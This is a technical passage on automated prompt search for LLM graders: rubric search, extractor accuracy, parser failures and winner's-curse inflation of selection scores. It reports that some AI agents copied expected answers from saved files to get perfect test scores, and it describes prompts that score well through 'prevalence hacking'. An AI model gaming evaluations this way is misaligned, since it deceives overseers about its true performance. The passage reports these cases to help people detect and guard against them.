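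This search can recover much of a marking standard from the labels alone. On one set of essays, a search that started from a one-line prompt asking for a score from 1 to 6 reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 on new essays, compared with 0.26 for the official rubric without any search. The refined rubrics contained rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Such rules can make a vague standard precise, but their wording doesn't show whether they reflect the standard or only fit a few tuning essays.

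A program can also write several rubrics at once. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on ratings of e-commerce chatbots. In one of them, Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model reads a limited number of labelled records and writes twelve rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. The program scores these and the current rubric on the same small batch and keeps the best of the thirteen. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the search can't, for example, break the output format. Kleinkop and colleagues found that none of the five methods worked best in every setting.

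### Learning from failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite any part of a prompt and works on many tasks besides grading. It divides the labelled items into a feedback set and a Pareto set, which correspond to the tuning and selection splits. In each round, the program picks an existing prompt and runs it on a small batch of feedback items. A model then reads the prompt, inputs, reasoning, outputs and scores, and writes a revised prompt. It can also read any explanations people gave for their labels.

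The revised prompt must first score higher than the old one on that same small batch. This is a weak test because the model was just given those items and their answers. If the prompt passes, the program runs it on the whole Pareto set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

GEPA differs most from the basic loop in how it chooses which prompt to edit next. Suppose prompt A gets 50 of the shop's 60 selection answers right. Prompt B gets only 46 right, including three about delivery fees that A gets wrong. A program that always edits the best prompt so far would abandon B. GEPA keeps both, because each is among the best on some answers, and removes a prompt only if another does at least as well on every answer and better on at least one. It picks the next prompt to edit at random, favouring those among the best on more answers. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest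 average score on the Pareto set.

This variety helped in tests with a small model, Qwen3 8B, on four tasks such as answering questions and following instructions. GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points, while always editing the best prompt improved it by 6.1. None of the tasks involved tuning a grader against people's opinions, and such labels are likely to contain more errors. GEPA never shows the text of selection answers to the model that writes the edits, but it records which prompts match which labels. If a label is wrong, GEPA can therefore keep a prompt because it is the only one that reproduces the error.

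Researchers have since used GEPA on expert labels. *WER is Unaware* (2025) tuned a grader that judges whether speech-recognition errors change the clinical meaning of a conversation with a patient. The search penalised the grader more for missing a dangerous error than for a minor misjudgement. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which applied GEPA to sentences in German constitutional rulings, used 20% of its labelled items for reflection and 20% for selection. The remaining 60% stayed outside the search, a much larger share than most projects set aside.

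GEPA's reflecting model reads a few failures at a time, so it can miss patterns that only show up across many answers. SPEAR uses an agent that writes and runs its own code to analyse all the tuning answers together. In one case, a grader had to choose among five verdicts on whether a chatbot had used the right search tools, and it kept giving the most common verdict in place of rarer ones. The agent counted how often the grader confused each pair of verdicts, then rewrote the definitions of the pair it confused most often. After four rounds of this, kappa had risen from about 0.20 to 0.95 in the best of five runs, and the other runs finished at 0.86 or higher.

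The agent sees the full text of the tuning answers. For the selection answers, it sees only the labels, the grader's verdicts and whether they match. This limited view, or the small number of labels, may still have led to overfitting. For one quality in a recruiting tool, a SPEAR prompt had a kappa of 0.820 on half of the selection answers but 0.377 on the other half, which Lu and colleagues had designated as a test set after the search.

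### Choosing examples for the prompt

Labelled answers can go directly into the prompt as examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy, a software library for building and tuning prompts, to add examples from 20 labelled answers, then tested the grader on ten others. Mean alignment, which is 1 minus the average distance between the human and grader scores, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only ten test answers, this is weak evidence of a real improvement.

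An example in the prompt gives the grader more information from a label than any rule does, because the grader sees the whole answer and its correct verdict. The program must exclude that answer when it scores the prompt, since the grader could copy the verdict. Lu and colleagues left examples out of their grader prompts for this reason. Taking all the examples from a separate tuning split also solves the problem.

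There are about 1.6 million ways to pick four examples from the shop's 80 tuning answers, far too many to try them all. Kleinkop and colleagues tested two ways of searching such a large set of combinations.

Simulated annealing starts with one set of examples and repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a single example. It always accepts a change that improves the score. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps the search leave a set that no single change can improve. In the usual version, the probability of accepting a drop of size d is exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The program accepts a drop of 0.02 in agreement about 37% of the time when T is 0.02, but only about 2% of the time when T has fallen to 0.005.

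A tree-structured Parzen estimator divides the sets it has already tried into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and models each group separately. If the headphones answer appears in many high-scoring sets and few low-scoring ones, the program will try more sets that contain it. Both methods use the labels twice, when they copy examples into the prompt and when they score the result.

Two DSPy methods search over instructions and examples together. In MIPROv2, a model proposes several instructions, and the program searches for the best-scoring combination of instruction and examples. SIMBA works in smaller steps, running the current prompts on small batches and then either adding a rule based on the results or changing the list of examples. MIPROv2 was a leading method before GEPA, but in Agrawal and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1 mini on six tasks, it gained 5.6 points while GEPA gained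 12.2. MIPROv2's prompts were also up to nine times as long as GEPA's, because worked examples take up a lot of space.

### Choosing which answers to label

The methods described so far need existing labels. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts without any and selects which answers people should label next.

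The program looks for answers on which the grader is uncertain. It scores each answer at four levels of randomness and in five rephrased versions, then adds the variances of the two sets of scores. To avoid choosing 20 answers about the same topic, it sorts the answers into clusters and rewards a selection spread evenly across them. People label the chosen batch. A model then compares these labels with the grader's scores and describes the grader's errors, and a second call to the model rewrites the prompt.

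On summaries and health-coaching conversations, most of the improvement came within five rounds, after people had labelled about 16% of the training items. When items were chosen at random, people had to label 32% to 50% of them to reach similar accuracy. In some experiments, however, errors on new items rose again in later rounds, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Each new prompt in their loop replaces the last one, even if it is worse. They recommend stopping at around the fifth round. Developers need a separate selection split to decide when to stop, because otherwise they end up using the test labels to choose the prompt.

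Labels collected this way suit the tuning split but not the audit split, because the program picks answers that the grader finds difficult.

### AutoRefine, a detailed case

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tuned graders at Meta that decide whether code changes written by an AI agent are good enough. In the first experiment, the labels came from running tests that the grader couldn't see. These labels are more objective than most human ratings, so it's easier to tell whether the search itself works.

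The search maximises Scott's pi, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the shop, that average is 71%, so chance agreement is 0.71² + 0.29², or 58.8%. This gives a pi of 0.61, almost identical to kappa. The two measures differ more when the pass rates are far apart. A grader that approved all the shop's answers would have a kappa of 0 but a pi of about −0.18, so pi penalises such a prompt more than kappa does.

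In each round, the program runs the current prompt on the tuning split. Wherever the grader's verdict disagrees with the label, Claude Opus 4.7 reads both, along with the grader's reasons, and suggests edits. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one. Otherwise, repeated edits to catch missed failures could produce a prompt that rejects almost everything. A second call applies the edits but must keep the prompt under a maximum length, which limits how many special cases can accumulate.

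The loop stops when agreement reaches a target level, when no disagreements remain, or after five rounds. The program then chooses among the prompts it produced, using a separate validation split. The tuning splits contained only 125 to 127 code changes.

For the first experiment, Shahidi and colleagues had 417 changes, of which 64 failed their tests. They put 127 in the tuning split and raised the share of failures there to about 30%, so that the search had enough mistakes to learn from. The validation and test splits had 85 changes each and kept the natural rate of about 15%. Both graders also saw the change that a human engineer had made for the same task. The results on the test split were:

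| | Pi | Failures caught | Failure verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric grader, before | 0.36 | 50% | 42% |
| Rubric grader, after | 0.60 | 64% | 68% |
| Pass-or-fail grader, before | 0.46 | 38% | 80% |
| Pass-or-fail grader, after | 0.54 | 73% | 53% |

The rubric grader adds up five weighted checks and compares the total with a pass mark. A better pass mark can't fully explain its gain, because with the original prompt, even the best possible pass mark for the test split gave a pi of only 0.42. The pass-or-fail grader improved less clearly, since it caught more failures but also raised more false alarms. All these figures depend on only 13 failures in the test split, and each search ran once, so another run might have found a better or worse prompt.

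When the grader wasn't given the engineer's version, the same loop reached a pi of only 0.35 on the validation split, and the grader caught 5 of the split's 13 failures. Prompt search can't make up for evidence the grader isn't given. Engineers who reviewed a sample of changes with the same limited information also missed nearly all the failures.

The second experiment used labels from everyday work: whether a team had merged a change or abandoned it. These labels need no extra annotation but are noisier, because a team may abandon a good change that duplicates another. To reduce this noise, a "teacher" model read each tuning item with its label before the search and tried to explain the outcome. It dropped 19 of the 125 items, mostly because it couldn't explain them. On 17 new changes, pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but the number of correct verdicts rose only from 10 to 13. The 95% interval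 for the gain in pi was 0.00 to 0.74.

### Why trying many prompts helps

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the loop works by learning from its mistakes, as it seems to. The paper studies methods like TextGrad, which borrow the idea of a gradient from ordinary machine learning, where it shows how to adjust a model's numerical settings to reduce its errors. In prompt search, a model's criticism of the current prompt is supposed to play the same role.

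If the comparison were accurate, criticism based on wrong answers should lead to worse prompts. Melcer and colleagues deliberately used wrong answers when tuning prompts for science questions, arithmetic and logic puzzles, and found no significant drop in accuracy on new questions. They think the edits mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely a lesson from any one question. But these tasks have objective answers that a capable model can often work out without labels. A grader has to learn a particular organisation's standard, so wrong labels may do more harm when tuning a grader prompt.

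They then tested how much it helps to check new prompts before using them. On the logic puzzles, 40 runs adopted every new prompt without checking it. Other runs, 15 for each number of variants, wrote between one and five variants at each step, scored them on a validation set and adopted the best only if it beat the current prompt. Accuracy was significantly higher with five variants than without checking (p = 0.0014), but one variant gave no detectable improvement (p = 0.44).

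The program can already reject a bad edit with a single variant, so the advantage of using five variants suggests that much of the gain comes from trying more prompts and keeping one that happens to score well. The evidence covers only one task and one model, and 15 runs could easily miss a small benefit from rejecting bad edits. This explanation does fit the results for AutoCalibrate, which made more than half of its gain before it revised anything.

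A prompt can also score well for a bad reason. In some of the logic puzzles, the correct answer was "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. One of the best prompts told it never to accept "unknown" too early and falsely claimed that every puzzle had a definite answer. This raised accuracy because "unknown" was rarely correct. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". The shop's search could add a similar instruction, such as "Almost all answers are supported, so fail one only if you are certain." Since most of the labelled answers are supported, that instruction could raise percent agreement while lowering specificity.

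## Extracting and parsing answers before they are graded

The search methods described so far assume that a program can read the models' outputs, but often an extractor has to find the relevant part first. Before grading, it can extract an answer from a longer output, such as the final number from a page of working. After grading, it extracts the verdict from the grader's reply, which developers usually call parsing.

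An extractor may return a final answer, such as an option letter, or a text span, which is a passage copied word for word. It may also return structured fields, which are named values such as "return deadline: 30 days", often stored in a text format called JSON. The shop could use an extractor to copy the sentence about returns from a long, chatty reply, so that the grader only has to compare that sentence with the policy.

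The simplest extractors are regular expressions (regexes), search patterns such as "take whatever follows 'The answer is'". Regexes are fast and always give the same result on the same text, but the example above would find nothing in a reply that ends with "Answer: 42". An LLM can extract the answer instead. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) prompted the open-weight model Qwen 3 30B to return each answer as JSON, and listed the permitted values when the answer had to come from a fixed set.

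Some outputs contain no answer to extract, and an extractor that has no way to report this has to guess. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, found many replies that broke off early, repeated themselves or refused the question, and labelled them "invalid" instead of "incorrect". Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, treat "No valid answer" as the right extraction when a reply offers several answers without any reasoning that settles on one.

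### Scoring an extractor against people

Developers check an extractor by comparing its answers with those people extracted by hand from the same sample. Exact match counts an extraction as right only if it is identical to the human one. It suits option letters and dates but not values that people can write in several ways. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, extract 22 fields from each of 91 articles. Every model scored 0% by exact match on the main performance result, because of differences such as a decimal in place of a percentage. When scored by meaning, the models were right on that result in 89% to 98% of articles.

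Token overlap gives credit for partly matching spans. A token is a word or part of a word, and one common measure, Jaccard overlap, is

overlap = (tokens in both spans) / (tokens in either span)

Developers then choose how much overlap counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automated prompt searches, mostly for contract-review systems. The overlap threshold for an extracted clause was 0.50. Correct extractions fell below it because they quoted only the operative sentence or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers also do.

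Suppose a shop employee marks "Thanks for getting in touch about your recent order. You can return unopened headphones within 30 days" as the relevant span, and the extractor copies only the second sentence. The spans share 8 of 17 words, an overlap of 0.47, so a good extraction fails. If the employee instead marks "You can return your headphones within 30 days if they are unopened" and the extractor stops after "days", the overlap is 8 of 12 words, or 0.67, so the extraction passes without the condition.

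For structured fields, precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of the values in the text that the extractor found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) used a regex as its baseline for extracting heart measurements from medical reports. The regex had a precision of 0.832, a recall of 0.727 and an F1 of 0.776, so it missed more than a quarter of the values. The study also used the regex to confirm values that LLMs had extracted. This slightly lowered precision for some models, because the regex rejected correct values where the report contained a typo.

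### Rules and LLMs compared

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared regex-based grading with LLM graders on answers from 36 models to 15 benchmarks. They prompted the models to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. The rule-based method extracted that answer with a regex and compared it with the reference using a fixed rule. The LLM grader read the whole reply and did the extraction and comparison in one step. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on five of the benchmarks.

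| Benchmark | Regex and rule | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 65.9 | 95.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 88.7 | 56.9 | 97.0 |
| CoQA (answers from a passage) | 67.0 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 58.7 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.4 | 71.2 | 99.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter grader did better than the rules on all 15 benchmarks, while the smallest grader did worse than them on 14. A larger LLM supplied the verdicts treated as correct, which may bias the comparison slightly towards the LLM graders, though its verdicts matched 97.5% of 3,212 human labels.

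The rules failed at different steps for different models. On maths problems, Llama-3 70B often didn't follow the requested format and lost 30.4 points of accuracy, 29.0 of them because the regex couldn't parse its answers. Gemma-3 27B followed the format when answering from a passage, but it still lost 28.7 points, mostly because its answers were wordier than the references. A developer who checked only the share of answers that could be parsed would have missed Gemma's loss.

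Yu and colleagues measured extraction separately from grading. On tasks outside their training data, the best of three regex toolkits extracted 74.4% of answers correctly and GPT-4 extracted 69.6%, so an LLM extractor isn't automatically better than rules, although GPT-4 is now an old model. A 500-million-parameter model they trained for extraction reached 93.4%. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on GSM8K, depending on which toolkit's regexes extracted its answers. *xVerify* (2025) also trained small models, to check long reasoning answers, and even the smallest beat every other method tested except GPT-4o.

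Extraction gets harder when the value isn't in one obvious place. The models that Sulaimanov and colleagues tested matched the experts on 89% to 93% of simple categories, such as publication year. They matched on only 3% to 16% of fields that required judgement or information from several sections, though exact-match scoring understates their performance.

### Tuning the extractor's prompt

A developer can tune an extractor's prompt with the same search used for a grader's, with human extractions as the labels. Suppose the shop wants the product, the deadline and the condition from each reply. Exact match on the whole record gives 0 both to a prompt that gets two fields right and to one that gets none, so the search can't favor the better prompt. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) presents a score that gives partial credit for each field, with weights set by the developer. It also ranks the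 mismatches by how much correcting each would add to the score, and passes this list to the model that rewrites the prompt. When used in GEPA, the score helped or made no difference on every dataset in the study. But if the shop leaves the condition out of the record, the score won't reward prompts for extracting it.

Tuning a prompt doesn't always help. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026) had an LLM sort organisations and hobbies from interviews into categories. Two other models rewrote the prompt after seeing its errors on 20 items. Only 7 of the 20 rewritten prompts did better on the 30 held-out items, by about 4 points on average. People had already revised the original instructions several times, which may have left little to improve.

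Results also vary with the model and the data field being extracted. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard prompt additions on three models from 2024, asking the model either to think step by step or to review its own answer. For background details of medical trials, these additions changed accuracy by less than 4 points. For trial outcomes, asking for a review raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 28% to 63%.

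Extractors can also overfit. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports an accuracy of 84.4% on ten trials from another team's study. The developers then adjusted their method and reached 96.3%. Because the first result prompted the adjustment, the higher figure probably overstates the system's accuracy on new trials.

### How errors compound

Suppose an extractor is right 95% of the time, and the grader is right 92% of the time when it receives a correct extraction. If every extraction error spoils the verdict, 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87%, of the verdicts are correct. More generally,

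correct verdicts = e × g + (1 − e) × h

where e is the extractor's accuracy, g is the grader's accuracy after a correct extraction, and h is the share of wrong extractions that still lead to a correct verdict. If h is one half, the total rises to about 90%.

Judging by the figures from Yu and colleagues, h can be large. The best regex toolkit extracted 74.4% of answers correctly but reached the right verdict on 88.7%. Even if every correct extraction led to a correct verdict, more than half of the wrong extractions must have done so too. This happens because a wrong answer usually still counts as wrong when the toolkit misreads it.

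The damage therefore falls mainly on supported answers. The shop's grader passes 90% of the 140 supported answers and fails 70% of the 60 unsupported ones. If an extractor loses 5% of each group and the program counts lost answers as UNSUPPORTED, passing supported answers drop from 126 to about 120, while failing unsupported answers rise from 42 to about 43. Agreement falls from 84% to 81%, and the grader looks stricter than it is.

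Auditing the extractor separately shows which part of the grading pipeline needs work. *LogicSkills* (2026) sampled 100 extractions and had an evaluator compare each with the original reply. The evaluator flagged five, and a person reviewed those and ten others. The estimated accuracy was 98% to 99%, which assumes the evaluator missed no errors in the 85 that no person reviewed. In the one clear failure, the model changed its answer partway through the reply and the extractor kept the old one.

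### How a broken prompt can win

A prompt search keeps any edit that improves the score, even if the gain comes from a fault in the parser. In one of Wahi's early systems, a search was tuning a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. The model that wrote the edits replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". The grader then returned prose without any of the expected scores, and the parser silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the broken prompt.

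A parser that always returns 3 can beat a working grader on mean absolute error, because guesses near the middle of the scale tend to keep the average error small. Suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a grader gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The grader ranks them perfectly but is off by 1 each time, while the parser is off by only 0.5 on average. Kappa would have exposed the fault, because it is 0 when a parser gives every program the same score. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the prompt, but a table in the same paper counts the incident among the automated rejections.

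Scoring code can also cause a search to reject a good prompt. In another of Wahi's searches, an edit changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The findings were correct, but the scoring script could only handle an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding program handles a crash, this either stops the run or gives the prompt 0%, in which case the search discards it.

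The same kind of mismatch can occur without a crash. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tested a small model that classifies security logs. The model wrote "Threat Type", but the parser looked for "THREAT_TYPE", so accuracy on 50 logs was 0%. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same outputs. Accuracy on severity, whose field name both parsers recognised, stayed at 58%. The tolerant parser also merged detailed labels into broader categories, so the field name may not explain the whole difference.

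Prompt search can also raise scores through the overlap threshold. If the human spans include greetings and standard preambles, a prompt that makes the extractor copy them too will reach the 0.50 threshold more often without finding more of the important clauses.

### Guarding the scoring step

Developers should count an unreadable verdict as a failure. On a pass-or-fail task, this means counting it as a disagreement with the label. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can mean assigning the largest error possible for the reference score, which is always at least 2 points. The placeholder prompt would then have had an error of 2 or more instead of 0.92. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used a similar rule, which marked unreadable verdicts as "unknown" and scored the response as a failure. None of its 72,620 verdicts triggered the rule.

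Other defaults are harder to notice. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, tries several regexes in turn and picks a random answer if they all fail. With ten options, the random answer is correct about one time in ten. Another default is to leave out unreadable cases, which changes what the average covers. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), Claude refused to grade two of six safety questions, so the average covered only the other four. The published results didn't show this until the developers noticed and added counts of graded questions and refusals.

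Counting unreadable outputs as failures still mixes formatting with quality, so a report should also give the share of outputs that the program could read. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which studies how models handle compressed language, found that some models seemed to improve partly because the extractor could read more of the shorter replies. For Gemma-4-E4B on science and maths questions, the readable share rose from 49% to 88%. The study doesn't report accuracy gains where the original readable share was below 95%.

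Reporting a result as a range can show how much unreadable replies might affect it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates how often graders change their verdicts, once without the unreadable replies and once counting each of them as a change. In *AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier messages bias a model's verdicts, 7.09% of replies were unreadable. Under the least favourable assumption about them, the main effect shrank from −0.17 to −0.025.

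Checking the output format before scoring would prevent crashes like the one over the list of findings. Wahi's program applies each edit provisionally and rejects it, even if an LLM reviewer approves it, unless the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format. This covers only the prompt, so developers should also run the new prompt on a few answers and inspect the replies. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found graders that returned valid JSON with empty fields, so this inspection has to confirm that each field holds a permitted value.

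Developers can also plant cases that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi came across this idea by accident when one of 47 contract cases turned out to have a faulty reference answer, which required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some runs still scored 47 out of 47 because the AI agents had found saved results on disk and copied the expected answers. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now recommends planting one such case in each test suite and auditing whenever a system gets a perfect score.

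This works less well for a grader that returns only SUPPORTED or UNSUPPORTED, which can match a deliberately wrong label by mistake. A planted case needs an answer that nobody would produce by chance, such as an arbitrary phrase, and it has to stay out of the tuning split, where the search would learn from its false label. Even then, it can only reveal leaked answers, so it wouldn't have caught the parser that filled in a 3. Wahi also notes that a selective exploit could avoid detection by failing the planted case.

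## Why the winning prompt scores higher on the anchors than it deserves

The winning prompt's score can be too high even when the parser works and every label is right. The program tests each prompt on a limited number of labelled answers, so luck affects every score, and the prompt with the highest score has usually had more luck than its rivals. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that it affects anyone who compares prompts by their agreement with human labels and then reports the best result. The bias arises even though the search changes only the instructions, not the model.

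### How luck gets into the winning score

The measured agreement of prompt i has two parts:

m_i = a_i + e_i

Here a_i is the prompt's true agreement, the rate it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar answers, and e_i is the error from testing it on a few. For a prompt chosen in advance, e_i averages zero. But the program picks the prompt with the largest m_i, and a positive e_i makes a prompt more likely to be picked.

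Suppose two prompts are equally good, and luck either adds two correct verdicts to each prompt's count or takes two away, with equal chance. Of the four equally likely combinations, three give a winning count that is two too high and one gives a winning count that is two too low. The winner's score is therefore one verdict too high on average, even though neither prompt's score is biased.

In the shop, suppose a search produces 20 grader prompts that would all agree with the staff on 84% of new answers, and scores them on the 60 selection answers. The standard error of each score is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 60), or about 4.7 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

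84 + 1.87 × 4.7 ≈ 93%

An exact calculation gives 92%, because scores can't exceed 100%. On next month's answers, the winning prompt will still agree with the staff only 84% of the time.

The prompts' errors are correlated because all 20 prompts grade the same 60 answers. A split with many easy answers raises every prompt's score, so it doesn't help one prompt beat another. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected score is about 90%. With two equally accurate prompts at that correlation, one would be right and the other wrong on about 8 of the 60 answers. Prompts that are light edits of each other may differ on fewer, which reduces the inflation further.

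Labelling more answers reduces the inflation faster than trying more prompts increases it. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 raises the multiplier only from 1.87 to 2.51, while labelling four times as many answers would halve the inflation.

Choosing the top-scoring prompt is still sensible, since it is usually better than average when the prompts truly differ in quality. Melcer and colleagues' logic-puzzle result fits this, although in many of their other experiments, checking edits on a validation set brought no improvement.

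### What the overstatement depends on

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the case where the candidates differ in quality. In each round, a program compares K candidate prompts with the current prompt on n items. The measured gain of candidate k is

measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k

- Δ_k is the candidate's true gain over the current prompt. Across candidates, it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If most edits do harm, μ is negative.
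- c is an error that all the candidates share, because the program compares them with the same current prompt on the same items.
- η_k is the candidate's own error, with standard deviation e_η.

The candidate with the largest measured gain then overstates its true gain by an average of

overstatement = (1 − h_w²) × σ_w × κ_K + E[c]

- σ_w is the spread of measured gains within a round apart from the shared error, √(s² + e_η²).
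- h_w² is the share of that variance that reflects real differences, s² / σ_w².
- κ_K is the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.87 for 20.
- E[c] is the average shared error. It is zero if the program draws fresh items for the round.

If the shop's prompts are all equally good, s is 0 and so is h_w². With a correlation of 0.5, e_η is 3.3 points, and the formula gives the same 6 points of inflation as before. If the prompts' true agreement also varies with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, h_w² is 0.5. The winner then appears to beat the average candidate by about 9 points, and half of that lead is luck.

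A search program can estimate e_η if it logs which items each candidate got right. The square of e_η is the variance of the item-by-item difference between two candidates, divided by 2n.

The formula describes the best candidate before the program decides whether to accept it. Accepting only candidates with a positive measured gain adds more bias when most edits do harm. Suppose an edit lowers true agreement by 4.7 points, and the standard error of its measured gain is also 4.7 points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average about 2.5 points.

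### What reusing the same items adds

The shop's search would score every round on the same 60 answers. Reusing the answers would do limited damage if the program wrote all k prompts before scoring any of them. With n answers, the chance that any score is off by more than ε would be at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n), so the likely error would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this reasoning fails when later choices depend on earlier scores. Each score reveals something about those particular items, and the next prompt can build on it. Suppose the shop's program tries ten arbitrary rules that don't help on new answers. Each rule changes the verdict on one selection answer and is as likely to make it wrong as right. If the program tests ten prompts with one rule each and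 keeps the best, it gains one answer. If it tests the rules in turn and keeps each one that raises the score, it gains about five. The selection score then rises by about 8 points while true agreement stays the same.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k, the number of submissions. The paper's algorithm, also called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so entrants get no feedback on small gains due to luck. Its worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout also restricts feedback. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result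 on the held-out data, the analyst learns only that they match. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out result with noise added. The number of results Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that turn out to be overfitted grows no faster than n².

These guarantees are too weak for most anchor sets. For 20 prompts and 60 answers, (log k / n)^(1/3) is 0.37, or 37 points, before multiplying by the constant in the bound. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 24,000 answers. Ordinary use can also cause much less overfitting than the worst case. In the real competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, the usual leaderboard showed little overfitting.

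### How large the inflation was in real searches

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model was shown four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The program scored these instructions on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on another 600 items that the search never used.

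The main study fixed its hypotheses in advance and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times for each number of selection items. With 16 selection items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 others. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, searches with 16 items raised scores on those items by 12.5 points on average, while true accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using more selection items also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. On TREC, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

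Most edits were harmful, so these searches had many chances to accept one that scored well by luck. In runs where the researchers tested every candidate on the 600 items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction.

Inflation grew over the rounds, but at a slowing rate. In the main study's searches with 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. The measured gains from first-round edits were 9.1 points too high on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted, though predictions for single tasks missed by up to 6 points. Edits accepted later were compared with an instruction that had already won on the same items, and their measured gains were only 5.2 points too high, whereas the model would predict 9.7 for fresh items.

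Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. When the current prompt's score is partly luck, the next candidate has to beat an inflated score, which keeps out some lucky edits but perhaps some real improvements too. They didn't isolate this effect. In a small trial on TREC, they drew new selection items every round, which should prevent lock-in. The search accepted about twice as many edits, but the true gain was smaller, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

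They also tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and their own simple loop on a newer model. The table compares each search's reported gain on its selection items with its gain on the 600 unused items, in percentage points.

| Search | Reported, 16 items | True, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | True, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
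| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple loop from a strong prompt, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With 16 items, the overstatement reached 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 for MIPROv2. These figures are for the scores the programs use internally to choose prompts. The paper that introduced GEPA reported results on separate test sets.

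A small selection set didn't always lead to a worse prompt. GEPA's true gains were about as large with 16 items as with 256, perhaps because scoring each candidate on 16 items used less of the budget, which let it build a pool of 91 candidates instead of 9. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of proposed instructions with either set size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its true gain.

### Stricter rules for accepting an edit

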